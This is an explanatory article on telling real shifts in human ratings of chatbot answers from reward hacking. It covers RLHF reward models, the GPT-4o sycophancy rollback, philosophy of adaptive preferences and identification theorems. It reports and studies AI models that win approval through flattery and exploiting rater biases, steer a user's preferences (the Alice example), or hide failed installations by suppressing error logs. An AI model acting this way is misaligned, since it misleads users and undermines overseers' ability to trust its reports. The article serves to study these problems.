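# When human ratings of AI outputs change: telling a shift in preferences from reward hacking

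## How human ratings are used, and why they can change

Human ratings of AI outputs are people's judgments of what an AI system has produced, such as a score out of five, a thumbs-up, or a vote for the better of two answers. Developers use them to train language models, the programs that write the replies in chatbots like ChatGPT, and public leaderboards use them to rank those models. Both uses treat a rating as a measurement of the output, but ratings change over time for several possible reasons. People may have come to value different things in an answer. Long use of chatbots may have changed what they expect an answer to look like. Or training may have produced a model that wins approval by exploiting weaknesses in how people judge. A developer would want to follow a real change in what people value and resist approval that rests on their mistakes, but the two can look the same in the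 ratings.

Suppose a company runs a chatbot with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every answer. In January, 70 percent of the votes are thumbs-up, and by December 80 percent are. Over the same year, the answers have become about 50 percent longer and warmer in tone, with more encouragement and more praise for the user's ideas. The company has to decide whether its product got better.

### How people give ratings

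Much of the training data comes from paid annotators. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the developer usually signs a contract with a data vendor, the two agree on detailed written instructions, and the annotators' judgments arrive in weekly batches. An annotator typically reads two answers to the same prompt (the user's request) and marks a preference on a scale, for instance from 1 (strongly prefers answer A) to 5 (strongly prefers answer B), with 3 for a tie. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. Developers mostly discard how strong the preference was and keep only which answer the annotator chose. Ordinary users also supply ratings, by clicking thumbs buttons or choosing between two answers that a product shows them.

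These methods collect both relative and absolute judgments. In a relative judgment, the rater chooses the better of two outputs seen side by side. In an absolute judgment, the rater assesses an output against a standard they have in mind. A thumbs-up is absolute because the user has nothing on the screen to compare the answer with. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, has collected both kinds of judgment with one row of buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, and both are bad.

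Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe such a vote with a threshold. The voter perceives the two answers as having qualities q_A and q_B, and rejects both if neither reaches a level r. Otherwise the better answer wins. If q_A is 6 and q_B is 5, A wins at a threshold of 4. At a threshold of 7, the voter rejects both answers, although A is still better than B by the same margin. Absolute judgments can therefore change while relative judgments stay the same. In Arena votes on unchanged models, Chen and colleagues found that people rejected both answers more and more often, while their choices between the two showed no trend in 2024.

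### From ratings to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people will probably rate highly. A second model, the reward model, predicts those ratings. Developers train it on ratings they have already collected.

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score, s, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

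$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If a long, warm answer scores 2 and a short, plain one scores 1, the formula gives the warm answer a 73 percent chance of being preferred. Equal scores give each answer a 50 percent chance. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73 percent, because only the difference counts. If raters become more generous to every answer by the same amount, the change doesn't affect a reward model that developers fit to choices between pairs. In *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject, Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

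To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and add an output layer that returns a single number for a whole answer. For each pair in the data, they compute the probability that the formula assigns to the annotator's actual choice, then adjust the model to reduce a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that probability. The penalty is 0.31 if the model gives 2 to the chosen answer and 1 to the rejected one, and 1.31 if the scores are swapped. This procedure doesn't distinguish between reasons for a choice. If annotators usually pick the longer answer, whether because it explains more or because it looks like more work, longer answers tend to score higher. Reward models also often disagree with people. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) puts their agreement in work published at the time at roughly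 60 to 75 percent.

Then comes the reinforcement learning itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a plain account of it: the developer presents the model with a prompt, scores the responses that the model writes, and updates the model so that higher-scoring responses become more likely. Human approval is one ingredient of the score among several, alongside signals for correctness and safety. The standard objective is

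$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r(x, y)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where π is the model in training and r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x. The second term is a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the model it started as, π_ref, and β sets how heavily the penalty weighs. It keeps the model from wandering off into strange text that happens to score well.

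A reward model reflects what particular people preferred when they gave their ratings. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that preferences drift both during and after labelling. Lambert and colleagues write that one of RLHF's unstated assumptions is that these shifts do not harm the reward as a target. They also suggest that rating answers all day may change an annotator's preferences.

### How leaderboards use votes

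Arena turns votes into a public ranking. A visitor types a prompt, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and votes; the site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes from this blind stage count. The site gives each model, rather than each answer, a Bradley–Terry score, choosing the scores that make the recorded wins and losses most probable. On the chess-style scale that Chen and colleagues use for these scores, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of the time.

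The votes are also used in training. Developers can test unreleased models on the site under codenames and, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, receive conversation data from these tests to help them improve the models. Arena's *Product Changelog* reports that since July 2026 the site has also ranked models with reward models based on millions of its users' preferences. A leaderboard is therefore only partly an outside check on training, because developers can optimize for it.

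### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without providing what its designers wanted it to measure. It is an instance of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control, an idea popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, longer answers may tend to be more thorough when nobody is aiming at approval, but a model trained hard on approval can produce long answers that aren't thorough.

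According to Lambert, the reward typically keeps climbing during such training, while the real quality of the answers rises, peaks and then falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured this relationship in an artificial setting, using a fixed reward model in place of human judges because human ratings are expensive.

Some reward hacking exploits errors in the reward model that a human would not make. For instance, a model may repeat rare tokens (fragments of text) because an accident in the reward model's training makes them score well, though a human reader would see gibberish. Another kind, exploitation of raters, gains approval through human errors or biases that the raters would reject if they were aware of them, such as mistaking a confident tone for knowledge.

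### Three explanations of the chatbot's rising approval

The company's ten-point rise could reflect a value shift, which is a lasting change in what raters care about in an output, and one they endorse when informed of its causes. In that case, the users want encouragement and fuller explanation more in December than they did in January, perhaps because they have found that they learn better from a patient answer. They would keep their new preference if the company told them how it had changed and what the chatbot had to do with it. A reward model fitted to the January ratings would then be out of date.

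It could also come from a norm formed through use, meaning that using the models gave people a shared expectation of what a good output is. This can happen without anyone thinking about warmth. After a year in which every answer opened with a kind word and ran to six paragraphs, a bare two-line reply looks rude or lazy, as a letter without a greeting does. People approve of an answer because it has the expected form, whether or not that form serves them better than another would.

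If ratings changed because the model is exploiting raters' mistakes, the users' preferences may not have changed at all. They still want correct and useful help, but they mistake length for thoroughness and praise for good judgment, and the model now gives them long answers with plenty of praise. If they were shown an error that the friendly tone had hidden, they would take back the thumbs-up. Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward signals for GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree). The users who tried it before release had seemed to like it.

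Warmth alone does not show whether a change in ratings reflects a shift in preferences or reward hacking. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth can make a model less reliable and more sycophantic. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes that empathy is the cause and tests prompts that confine warmth to emotional matters and keep factual answers direct.

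Votes on Arena favour the traits that the invented chatbot acquired. In Arena's *Sentiment Control*, an analysis of tone, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang treated answer length as an extra competitor in the regression and found that it mattered more than headers, bold type or lists. Both analyses are observational. A longer answer may include reasoning that improves it, and a cheerful model may also be more capable.

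The explanations can also overlap. Suppose the chatbot first wins approval through flattery that users would have objected to if they had noticed it. After some months, they are used to a warm opening, mark down answers that lack one, and pass the expectation on to colleagues. What began as exploitation has become a norm, because the model gained approval by changing what people expect. Some users may later reflect on the habit and be glad of it, which begins to look like a value shift, though it is debatable whether a preference with that history counts as a legitimate change. Others may feel cheated. A single ten-point rise can reflect ratings from all of these users in unknown proportions.

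### Causes to rule out first

The ten-point rise may be random variation, since people do not always give the same verdict on the same answer, and samples vary. If the company looked at 100 votes in each month, the difference between the two shares would have a standard error of about 6 points, so a 10-point rise would be weak evidence of a real change. With 10,000 votes a month, the standard error would be 0.6 points, and random variation could not plausibly explain the rise.

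Ratings can change because different people are voting. If 1,000 users each cast one vote in January, 700 of them favourable, and 125 of the dissatisfied users stop using the product during the year, the approval rate among the remaining 875 is 80 percent, up from 70 percent, although nobody changed their mind. With online product reviews, the pool of raters tends to become less satisfied over time. Chen and colleagues cite research in which early buyers liked a product more than later buyers did.

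The prompts may differ as well. OpenAI noticed in 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. A person wants a gentler and longer reply when asking how to get through a divorce than when asking for a unit conversion, even if their view of what makes an answer good hasn't changed.

Changed instructions or a changed interface can shift ratings suddenly. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that on 12 May 2026 Arena began to count votes from a new format, for which it had converted a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models. The prompts in these chats were longer and harder. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if it came from the same organisation as the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena corrected for each bias in its regression and told readers to expect scores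 to shift slightly as it added older votes of this kind. Response speed can also affect ratings. Lambert notes that users may think a model less intelligent if it replies too fast.

A model can also change while its product name stays the same. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o within its first year, and made no special effort to announce the April 2025 update because it expected the effect to be subtle. Approval may rise simply because an update made the answers better by standards users already held. OpenAI's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data cannot separate such an improvement from rater drift, which is any change over time in how raters judge the same item, because nobody in December was rating January's answers. Researchers therefore look for frozen models, which do not change, such as a dated snapshot or a fixed set of published weights (the numbers that make up a model). Chen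 and colleagues excluded 23 of the 129 models in their Arena data because the names could refer to a changing model.

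## What makes a change in preferences a real one

Even if the company with the popular chatbot had ruled out noise, new users and new prompts, and knew that its users preferred long, warm answers more in December than in January, it would still have to decide whether to train on the new preference. Philosophers were working on this problem long before chatbots, mostly with examples about work, marriage and oppression. Their writings suggest five tests of a value shift: the change lasts, people keep it after learning the facts, they endorse it on reflection, they endorse the process that caused it, and nobody produced it to win their approval. None of these tests gives the right answer in every case.

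### Whether the change lasts

Checking whether a change in preferences lasts helps screen out passing moods. A user who rejects an answer at midnight and likes it the next morning probably hasn't acquired a new value. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people over several sessions which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They distinguish "legitimate" changes of mind, such as those that come from exposure and reflection, from arbitrary ones caused by fatigue or inattention.

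A lasting preference can still be a poor guide to what someone values. In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour grapes*, a chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), calls this adaptive preference formation, in which people unknowingly adjust what they want to what they can get. Martha Nussbaum's *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. It describes women who put up with harsh conditions but, after a consciousness-raising programme, demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government. One reply is that the women had wanted better conditions all along and only lacked information about what they could ask for. On either reading, their earlier acceptance was weak evidence of what mattered to them. This doesn't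 mean that such preferences count for nothing, and Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* notes that few commentators claim they do.

The test can also reject a reasonable change because it was brief. *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) cites research finding that health and safety gained importance relative to values such as privacy and economic welfare early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The shift later partly reversed. People may have responded sensibly to an emergency that then eased.

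Elster suggests checking whether a new preference survives a return to the old conditions, which is a better test than how long it lasts. Suppose a farm labourer moves to the city and comes to prefer it. Returning to the countryside will restore his old preference if he had merely got used to the city, but won't by itself do so if he had learned what city life offers. The company could run the same test by giving its December users January's short, plain answers for a month. If they were soon just as content, they had probably adapted to whatever the chatbot gave them. The test isn't conclusive, because addiction can be irreversible too, and someone who learns still more may change back.

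People can stop adapting their preferences to what is available when their options improve. Elster discusses a finding from *The American Soldier* (1949) that soldiers were more frustrated about promotion in the services where promotion was more likely. Better odds may have inflated their hopes, or may have freed them from wanting only what they could get. Chen and colleagues found that Arena voters rejected both answers more and more often although the models had not changed. These voters may likewise have come to expect too much, or may have stopped settling for what early chatbots offered.

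### Whether people keep it after learning the facts

Elster would give more weight to the preferences of someone who has tried both alternatives than to those of someone who knows only one. He suggests letting people experiment without committing themselves, though he sees a drawback. People brought up in the countryside every second year would choose with more information but have less "character". The drawback is smaller for chatbots, since trying each style of answer for a week shapes a person much less than an upbringing does.

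An apparent preference can turn out to be a mistake when raters get more information. For example, raters who approved of long outputs may realize that they wanted thorough ones all along.

People cannot anticipate some changes in their preferences, no matter how much information they are given beforehand. L. A. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, starts from a thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has learned every physical fact about colour in a black-and-white room but doesn't know what it is like to see red until she leaves. Paul argues that people having a first child are in Mary's position. Having the child is epistemically transformative, because it teaches them something they could not have learned without it. For many it is also personally transformative, meaning that it may replace their core preferences with very different ones. A childless person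 therefore cannot work out beforehand what parenthood will be worth to them, and afterwards they may judge it by different preferences.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that asking what people would want if they were better informed deals with changes that come from learning. That question doesn't settle what to do when people change through drift, transformation or their own choice, because the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones.

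A single chat is unlikely to transform anyone in Paul's sense, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes how love can do so gradually. One coffee or dinner with a new acquaintance changes little, yet after decades together a person may have preferences and projects they could not have imagined. If years of talking to a chatbot had a comparable effect, there would be no obvious moment to inform the user and ask for a decision.

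### Whether people endorse the change and its cause

A person can like something and wish they didn't. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's immediate desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order values. On this view, if a user enjoys flattery but would rather not enjoy it, their values have not shifted.

Reflective endorsement can itself be a product of pressure. Colburn's *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011) discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to want to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to be rid of such disobedient wishes. On reflection she endorses obedience, yet the reluctance seems more her own. In a 2014 talk, *The Transformative Experience*, Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire, permanently, and that all your friends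 and relatives have already done it and tell you it is amazing. They are sincere, but they are judging as vampires, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that a human has reason to join them.

So it matters how the preference came about. Colburn holds that people decide for themselves what is valuable only if they would endorse their decision on reflection and if their reflection is free of influences that take the decision out of their hands. Such an influence is covert if it can explain the person's preference only while it stays hidden from them. If a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, viewers may want ice cream and believe they want it for its taste. Once they learn about the frames, they either find their own reason for wanting it or disown the craving. Colburn doesn't object to every unnoticed cause, since people don't consciously make themselves hungry before dinner.

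This suggests testing chatbots by telling users how an answer won their approval and seeing whether they still approve. Colburn borrows a similar example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. An advertisement may sell cosmetics by linking them to an unconscious desire for adventure, but the link becomes laughable if stated outright.

A person's approval of how their preferences changed doesn't show that the change is real if the process that changed them also produced the approval. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than nagging does, and it gradually makes her comfortable with fast food. She ends up content and approves of how the assistant influenced her, though she would have been horrified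 at the start. People can also rightly keep a preference while rejecting the process that produced it. For example, someone may love books but resent the teacher who bullied them into reading.

People also can't always fully endorse a change before it happens. Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who work to acquire a value they don't yet fully grasp. A student may take a music course hoping to come to love symphonies, though she can't yet say what is so good about them. She treats her present understanding as incomplete and works to improve it. Unlike Paul's would-be vampire, who makes one leap, she takes part in the change throughout. A user who asks a chatbot for blunt criticism, dislikes it for a month and then comes to rely on it has done something similar, unlike a user who drifts into expecting praise, even if both end up equally pleased.

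### Whether someone produced it to win approval

Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from wants that other people deliberately instil. He quotes the political theorist Steven Lukes, who suggested that the supreme exercise of power is to give others the desires you want them to have. Elster doubts that rulers can do this on purpose. He thinks subjects become content with little because constant frustration would be unbearable, not because their contentment benefits their rulers.

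That argument is weaker for RLHF. If a chatbot's manner changes what users want, and those users then give higher ratings, training on the ratings can reinforce the manner even if no one at the company planned it. Carroll and colleagues use formal models to show how an objective based on people's changing preferences can reward a system for changing them.

Still, this test is too strict if a developer applies it alone. Cooks and musicians want approval too, and they often leave people with tastes they are glad to have. The test is also too lenient, because it would accept the fox's change of mind about the grapes, which nobody else caused. If whatever caused a change was seeking approval, the developer has good reason to apply the other tests more carefully.

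### Norms, roles and the right target

Van de Poel and Kudina, drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, give a favourable account of norms formed through use of a technology, though such norms may look suspect because the technology helped to create them. For Dewey, the fact that people desire something ["only raises the question of its desirability; it does not settle it"]. On their account, a technology can put people in a situation where something feels wrong and their existing values give no clear guidance. People then investigate and try out responses. A response that works there and in later situations can become part of what a society values.

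Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, is one of van de Poel and Kudina's examples. Google presented privacy as the wearer's control over their own data, but people nearby couldn't tell whether a wearer in a restaurant or locker room was filming them, and they developed broader ideas of what privacy involves. The European "right to be forgotten" has a similar history. People had lost jobs over things that stayed online permanently, such as an old photograph, and after many individual disputes Europe recognised a right in 2014 to have some material removed.

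A norm with this kind of history can be legitimate even if nobody held it before the technology existed. Getting used to a chatbot's style is different, because it involves no problem and no investigation. The account explains how values change better than it shows which changes are good, and the abstract of *Understanding value change* describes normative accounts as relatively independent of descriptive ones.

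Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong target. In RLHF, annotators typically judge how well an answer follows instructions or whether it is harmful. They are judging whether the answer is good of its kind rather than whether they personally enjoy it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that developers should align an AI system with standards suited to its role, which for a general chatbot means the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would let a person's values grow through exploration, reflection or even drift, but would not manipulate them.

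This explains why people can come to like praise more without changing what good feedback is, just as a patient who prefers good news doesn't change what makes a diagnosis correct. But people learn what to expect of an assistant partly from the assistants they have used, so the standard can shift with their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave it to society to decide what the standard should be, and want everyone with a stake to take part.

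### Four changes in what users want

The four cases that follow are hypothetical, and in each the answer depends on why the users changed.

Users may come to prefer shorter answers because they learn that the extra paragraphs rarely help them. They will then probably still want short answers after seeing what a longer one would have added. That would be a value shift, or at least a better-informed way of pursuing what they already valued. Or they may have given up on thorough answers because the chatbot's long ones were always padded. This would be sour grapes, and the company could find out by offering a long answer with no padding. Or users may like short answers because they don't notice the missing warnings, and would change their minds if they saw what the chatbot had left out.

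**Phrases typical of AI.** Readers may tire of certain stock expressions and begin to mark down any answer that contains them. This change easily passes the fifth test, since the chatbot's own phrasing lost it approval. Van de Poel and Kudina's account also fits if readers have learned that the phrases often come with careless text. On reflection, though, a reader who finds that a careful person wrote the passage may drop the objection, or may think it unfair to reject a sound answer over one word. In that case, the dislike is more a useful rule of thumb and a norm formed through use than a value.

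Users who come to expect a friendly tone may have found that encouragement helps them persist, or they may only have got used to it. The company could keep a plain mode and make sure all users know about it. Elster argues that if people want something and know they are free to do otherwise, the lack of an alternative cannot have shaped what they want. Other influences still could have, so the company would also have to tell users that a kind tone can make an answer seem more reliable than it is. Users who say they like the kindness anyway, and still check the facts, have a preference worth respecting. Experiments on warmth can show how common such users are.

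A preference for **agreement** is the hardest to count as a value shift, at least when users treat agreement as evidence that they are right. Praise for a business plan is worth something only if a bad plan would have received a different answer. Once users learn that the chatbot would have praised either plan, they lose their reason for valuing the praise. The influence is covert in Colburn's sense, and few people would choose an adviser advertised as agreeing with whatever they say. But someone who wants sympathy after a terrible day, and knows that sympathy is all they are getting, is not making a mistake, although a good assistant might still decline to endorse a plan for revenge.

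### Who decides

A developer that acts on these tests will sometimes discount what its users say they like, so it may be accused of paternalism. Users are often the best judges of what helps them, and a company that labels their preferences "adaptive" may only be replacing their taste with its own. Elster insists that informed preferences must be those of the individuals concerned, "not of some superior body". Keeping to older ratings isn't neutral either. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user called Charlie, who at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot might keep encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

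The opposite fear is that a model will create the preferences it then satisfies. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Bob wants never to see conspiracy theories, but exposure to them would turn him into someone who always wants them. A system that aims at his satisfaction over time does best by exposing him to them, but his later satisfaction wouldn't justify changing him. We can't tell from the mathematics alone whether an influence is acceptable, because the same formal structure can also describe one that most people would welcome.

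Much of the dispute depends on whether users can judge the influence for themselves. If they can, a developer can give them the facts and a real alternative, then train on the judgments they make afterwards. This avoids simply obeying users without being very paternalistic. If they no longer approve of an empty compliment under those conditions, they have withdrawn their approval themselves. Alice's case is harder because she knows what happened and approves. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, some combination or neither, depending on whether the change was arbitrary or came from adopting new values. A company that profits from Alice's approval is poorly suited to make that judgment alone, which is a practical argument for giving outsiders a say in the standards, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose.

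## Why ratings alone cannot show the cause

A vote records only which answer a person chose. That choice can change because the person wants something different or because they believe something different about the answer. Economists call it an identification problem when several explanations predict exactly the same data, so that collecting more data of the same kind can't show which one is right.

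*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) illustrates the problem with a hand of poker. A player with good cards matches her opponent's bet instead of folding. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and judge from his confident manner that he has the better hand. The two aims are exact opposites in this hand, yet either explains her decision.

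### Why any set of wants can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. A reward function, R, represents what the person wants by giving a value to each action in each situation. A planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and it includes all of the person's skill, mistakes and biases. The behaviour, π, is what the person would do in every situation:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

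An observer tries to work out p and R from π. Armstrong and Mindermann make this task as easy as possible by assuming that the observer can already predict the person's behaviour perfectly.

Even then, every possible reward function R fits, because there is always a planner that ignores R and produces π anyway. The observer therefore can't rule out any set of wants without assuming something about how the person pursues them. A wrong guess could lead to a large loss. Whatever an AI system does on the person's behalf, at least one reward function that fits the behaviour makes the system's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

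Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and they find that some absurd explanations are about as short as an explanation can be. One is that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that the person wants only to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds. The program for either is barely longer than the shortest program that generates the behaviour itself. No explanation can have a much shorter program than that, because a program that generates an explanation can also be used to generate the behaviour.

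If we reverse everything a person wants, and also reverse the planner that turns those wants into actions, the predicted behaviour stays the same. The two reversals add almost nothing to the length of the program that describes the person, so the reversed explanation is almost as simple as the sensible one. We therefore cannot use simplicity to tell a user who values accuracy and usually recognises it from one who hates accuracy and consistently fails to avoid it.

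The remaining step is to show that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. It has to specify which biases people have and how strong they are. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that assumes people never make mistakes can leave all of this out. A short follow-up, *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, argues that preferences and biases together contain more information than behaviour does, so some of that information has to come from elsewhere.

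This last step is a conjecture and may be wrong. The sensible explanation could be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate such complicated behaviour. Even then, its mirror image would be a problem, because the two are about equally short. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that physicists can use either of two rival theories with identical predictions, since only the predictions matter to them. But an AI system that is supposed to give people what they want would do opposite things under R and its reverse.

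### A warm answer against an accurate one

The ambiguity also arises between explanations that are perfectly ordinary. Suppose the company's users choose between a warm answer with some mistakes and a plain, more accurate one. Let P be the share of votes that the warm answer wins. Its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of votes for it to votes against it, are

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = w - g$$

where w is the weight that users give to warmth and g is how much more accurate the plain answer seems to them, measured in the same units. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in scores split into two parts.

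In January, w is 0.595 and g is 1, so the log-odds are −0.405 and the warm answer wins 40 percent of the votes. By December, warm answers win 60 percent, and the log-odds have risen to 0.405. This could have happened because users care more about warmth, with w rising to 1.405 and g staying at 1. It could also have happened because mistakes in newer warm answers are harder to spot, with w staying at 0.595 and the perceived gap shrinking to 0.19 while the real gap is still 1.

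Both changes produce the same votes, though the first is a change in what users value and the second is exploitation of raters. With ten million votes, the company could estimate w − g very precisely but still could not estimate w or g separately. The perceived gap may also have shrunk because the warm answers really became more accurate. A higher w may also reflect a norm formed through use, since the equation includes how much warmth counts but not why it counts or whether users endorse it.

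If the company knew what users believed about the outputs, it could learn more from their ratings. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe a rater who adds up the values they place on each feature of a model's behaviour, weighted by how much of that feature they believe is present. They discuss an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it seemed to be holding the ball from the camera's angle. A developer who knew about this mistake could treat the approval as evidence that people want the ball grasped, rather than that they want a hand placed in front of it. Similarly, if the company learned that its users perceived a gap of only 0.19, it could work out that w was still 0.595.

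Knowing raters' beliefs is sometimes not enough to infer their values from their ratings. For example, if users thought that every extra unit of warmth came with one fewer unit of accuracy, the company could never learn from their votes how much each quality mattered. Lang and Forré show that the ratings determine the values if the rater's beliefs vary in enough different ways across the outputs.

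Watching the same users for longer does not necessarily help either. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the results. Suppose the options are chatbots, and one of them gives a good answer 30 percent of the time. A user who recognises every good answer but mistakes half of the bad ones for good will think that it succeeds 65 percent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that this user's choices follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased user whose chatbot actually succeeds 65 percent of the time, if both users start with the same expectations and learn in the same way. An observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which user is biased, however long the record. The proof covers biases that stay constant. It is an open question whether it extends to confirmation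 bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe.

### When raters see only part of the work

Raters can also miss a problem because it was never on their screen. A chatbot may read web pages that the user doesn't open, or run commands whose output the user never sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF under these conditions. It models a single rater whose values never change, so a value shift cannot explain any of its results. The rater sees part of the AI's work, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses whichever output seems more valuable given that belief, with some random error. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so it trains the AI to do work that looks good to the rater.

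Two kinds of error can separate how good the work looks from how good it is. The overestimation error is the amount by which a piece of work looks better than it is, and zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse than it is, and otherwise zero. Averaged over all of a model's work, these give

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^{+} - E^{-}$$

where J is the true value, J_obs is the apparent value, E⁺ is the overestimation error and E⁻ is the underestimation error.

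Lang and colleagues then compare the trained model with the best possible model, the one with the highest true value. The trained model shows *deceptive inflation* if its work looks better than the best model's and raters overestimate it more. It shows *overjustification* if raters underestimate its work less than the best model's, but its work is truly worse. By this definition, a model can show deceptive inflation without intending to deceive anyone.

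Their central theorem is that if training produces the best-looking model, and this is not the best one, the trained model must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that chance does not affect what the rater sees. The trained model has a higher J_obs than the best model and a lower J, so by the equation its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. This means that its E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification, or both.

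One of their examples is an AI agent that installs software while the rater reads a log of its commands. The agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If an installation fails and the log contains no error, the rater has to guess whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install the program. A rater who rarely suspects a hidden failure will prefer the clean log, and training will teach the agent to hide its errors.

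A rater's suspicion can also distort training. In another example, a successful installation normally prints no message, but the agent can choose to print a long report that the rater would rather not read. If the rater tends to assume that silence means the agent skipped the installation, training will favour the long report. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain the week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the time planning, but uses the whole hour to show how much work they did.

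Either reward hacking or a shift in preferences could explain why the hypothetical chatbot's answers got longer. The extra paragraphs may cover up a weak argument, or they may reassure users who suspect that short answers are lazy. In the second case, users would judge the chatbot's work more accurately in December than in January, but the answers would still be worse.

Lang and colleagues also consider a developer that knows exactly how the rater forms beliefs and has unlimited comparisons. In the example with the long report, the developer can work out the rater's values completely, apart from a constant that makes no difference. In the example with suppressed errors it can't, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. The choices reveal only an average of the values the rater puts on those two outcomes, so the developer could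 wrongly conclude that the rater likes suppressed errors. In four small simulations, standard RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a version that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the choices had left the rater's values ambiguous.

### Whether ordinary assumptions settle the matter

A natural objection is that common sense would settle most questions about ratings, and that the theorems only cause trouble for an observer who refuses to use it. People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and they mostly agree. If a friend takes a wrong turn on the way to the airport, we conclude that they made a mistake, not that they secretly wanted to miss the flight.

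Armstrong and Mindermann accept much of this. They hope that a few assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong, together with enough data, will be sufficient. They call these normative assumptions, and claim that observers supply them and cannot learn them from behaviour. Economists make similar assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server wants to win the game. Given that goal, the researchers could infer from the serves what each player believed about where to aim.

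Common sense helps less with the company's votes. It rules out a user who hates accuracy and keeps choosing it by mistake, but we can't use it to decide between a w of 1.405 and a g of 0.19. Normal users often grow fond of a friendly manner, and they also often miss well-hidden mistakes.

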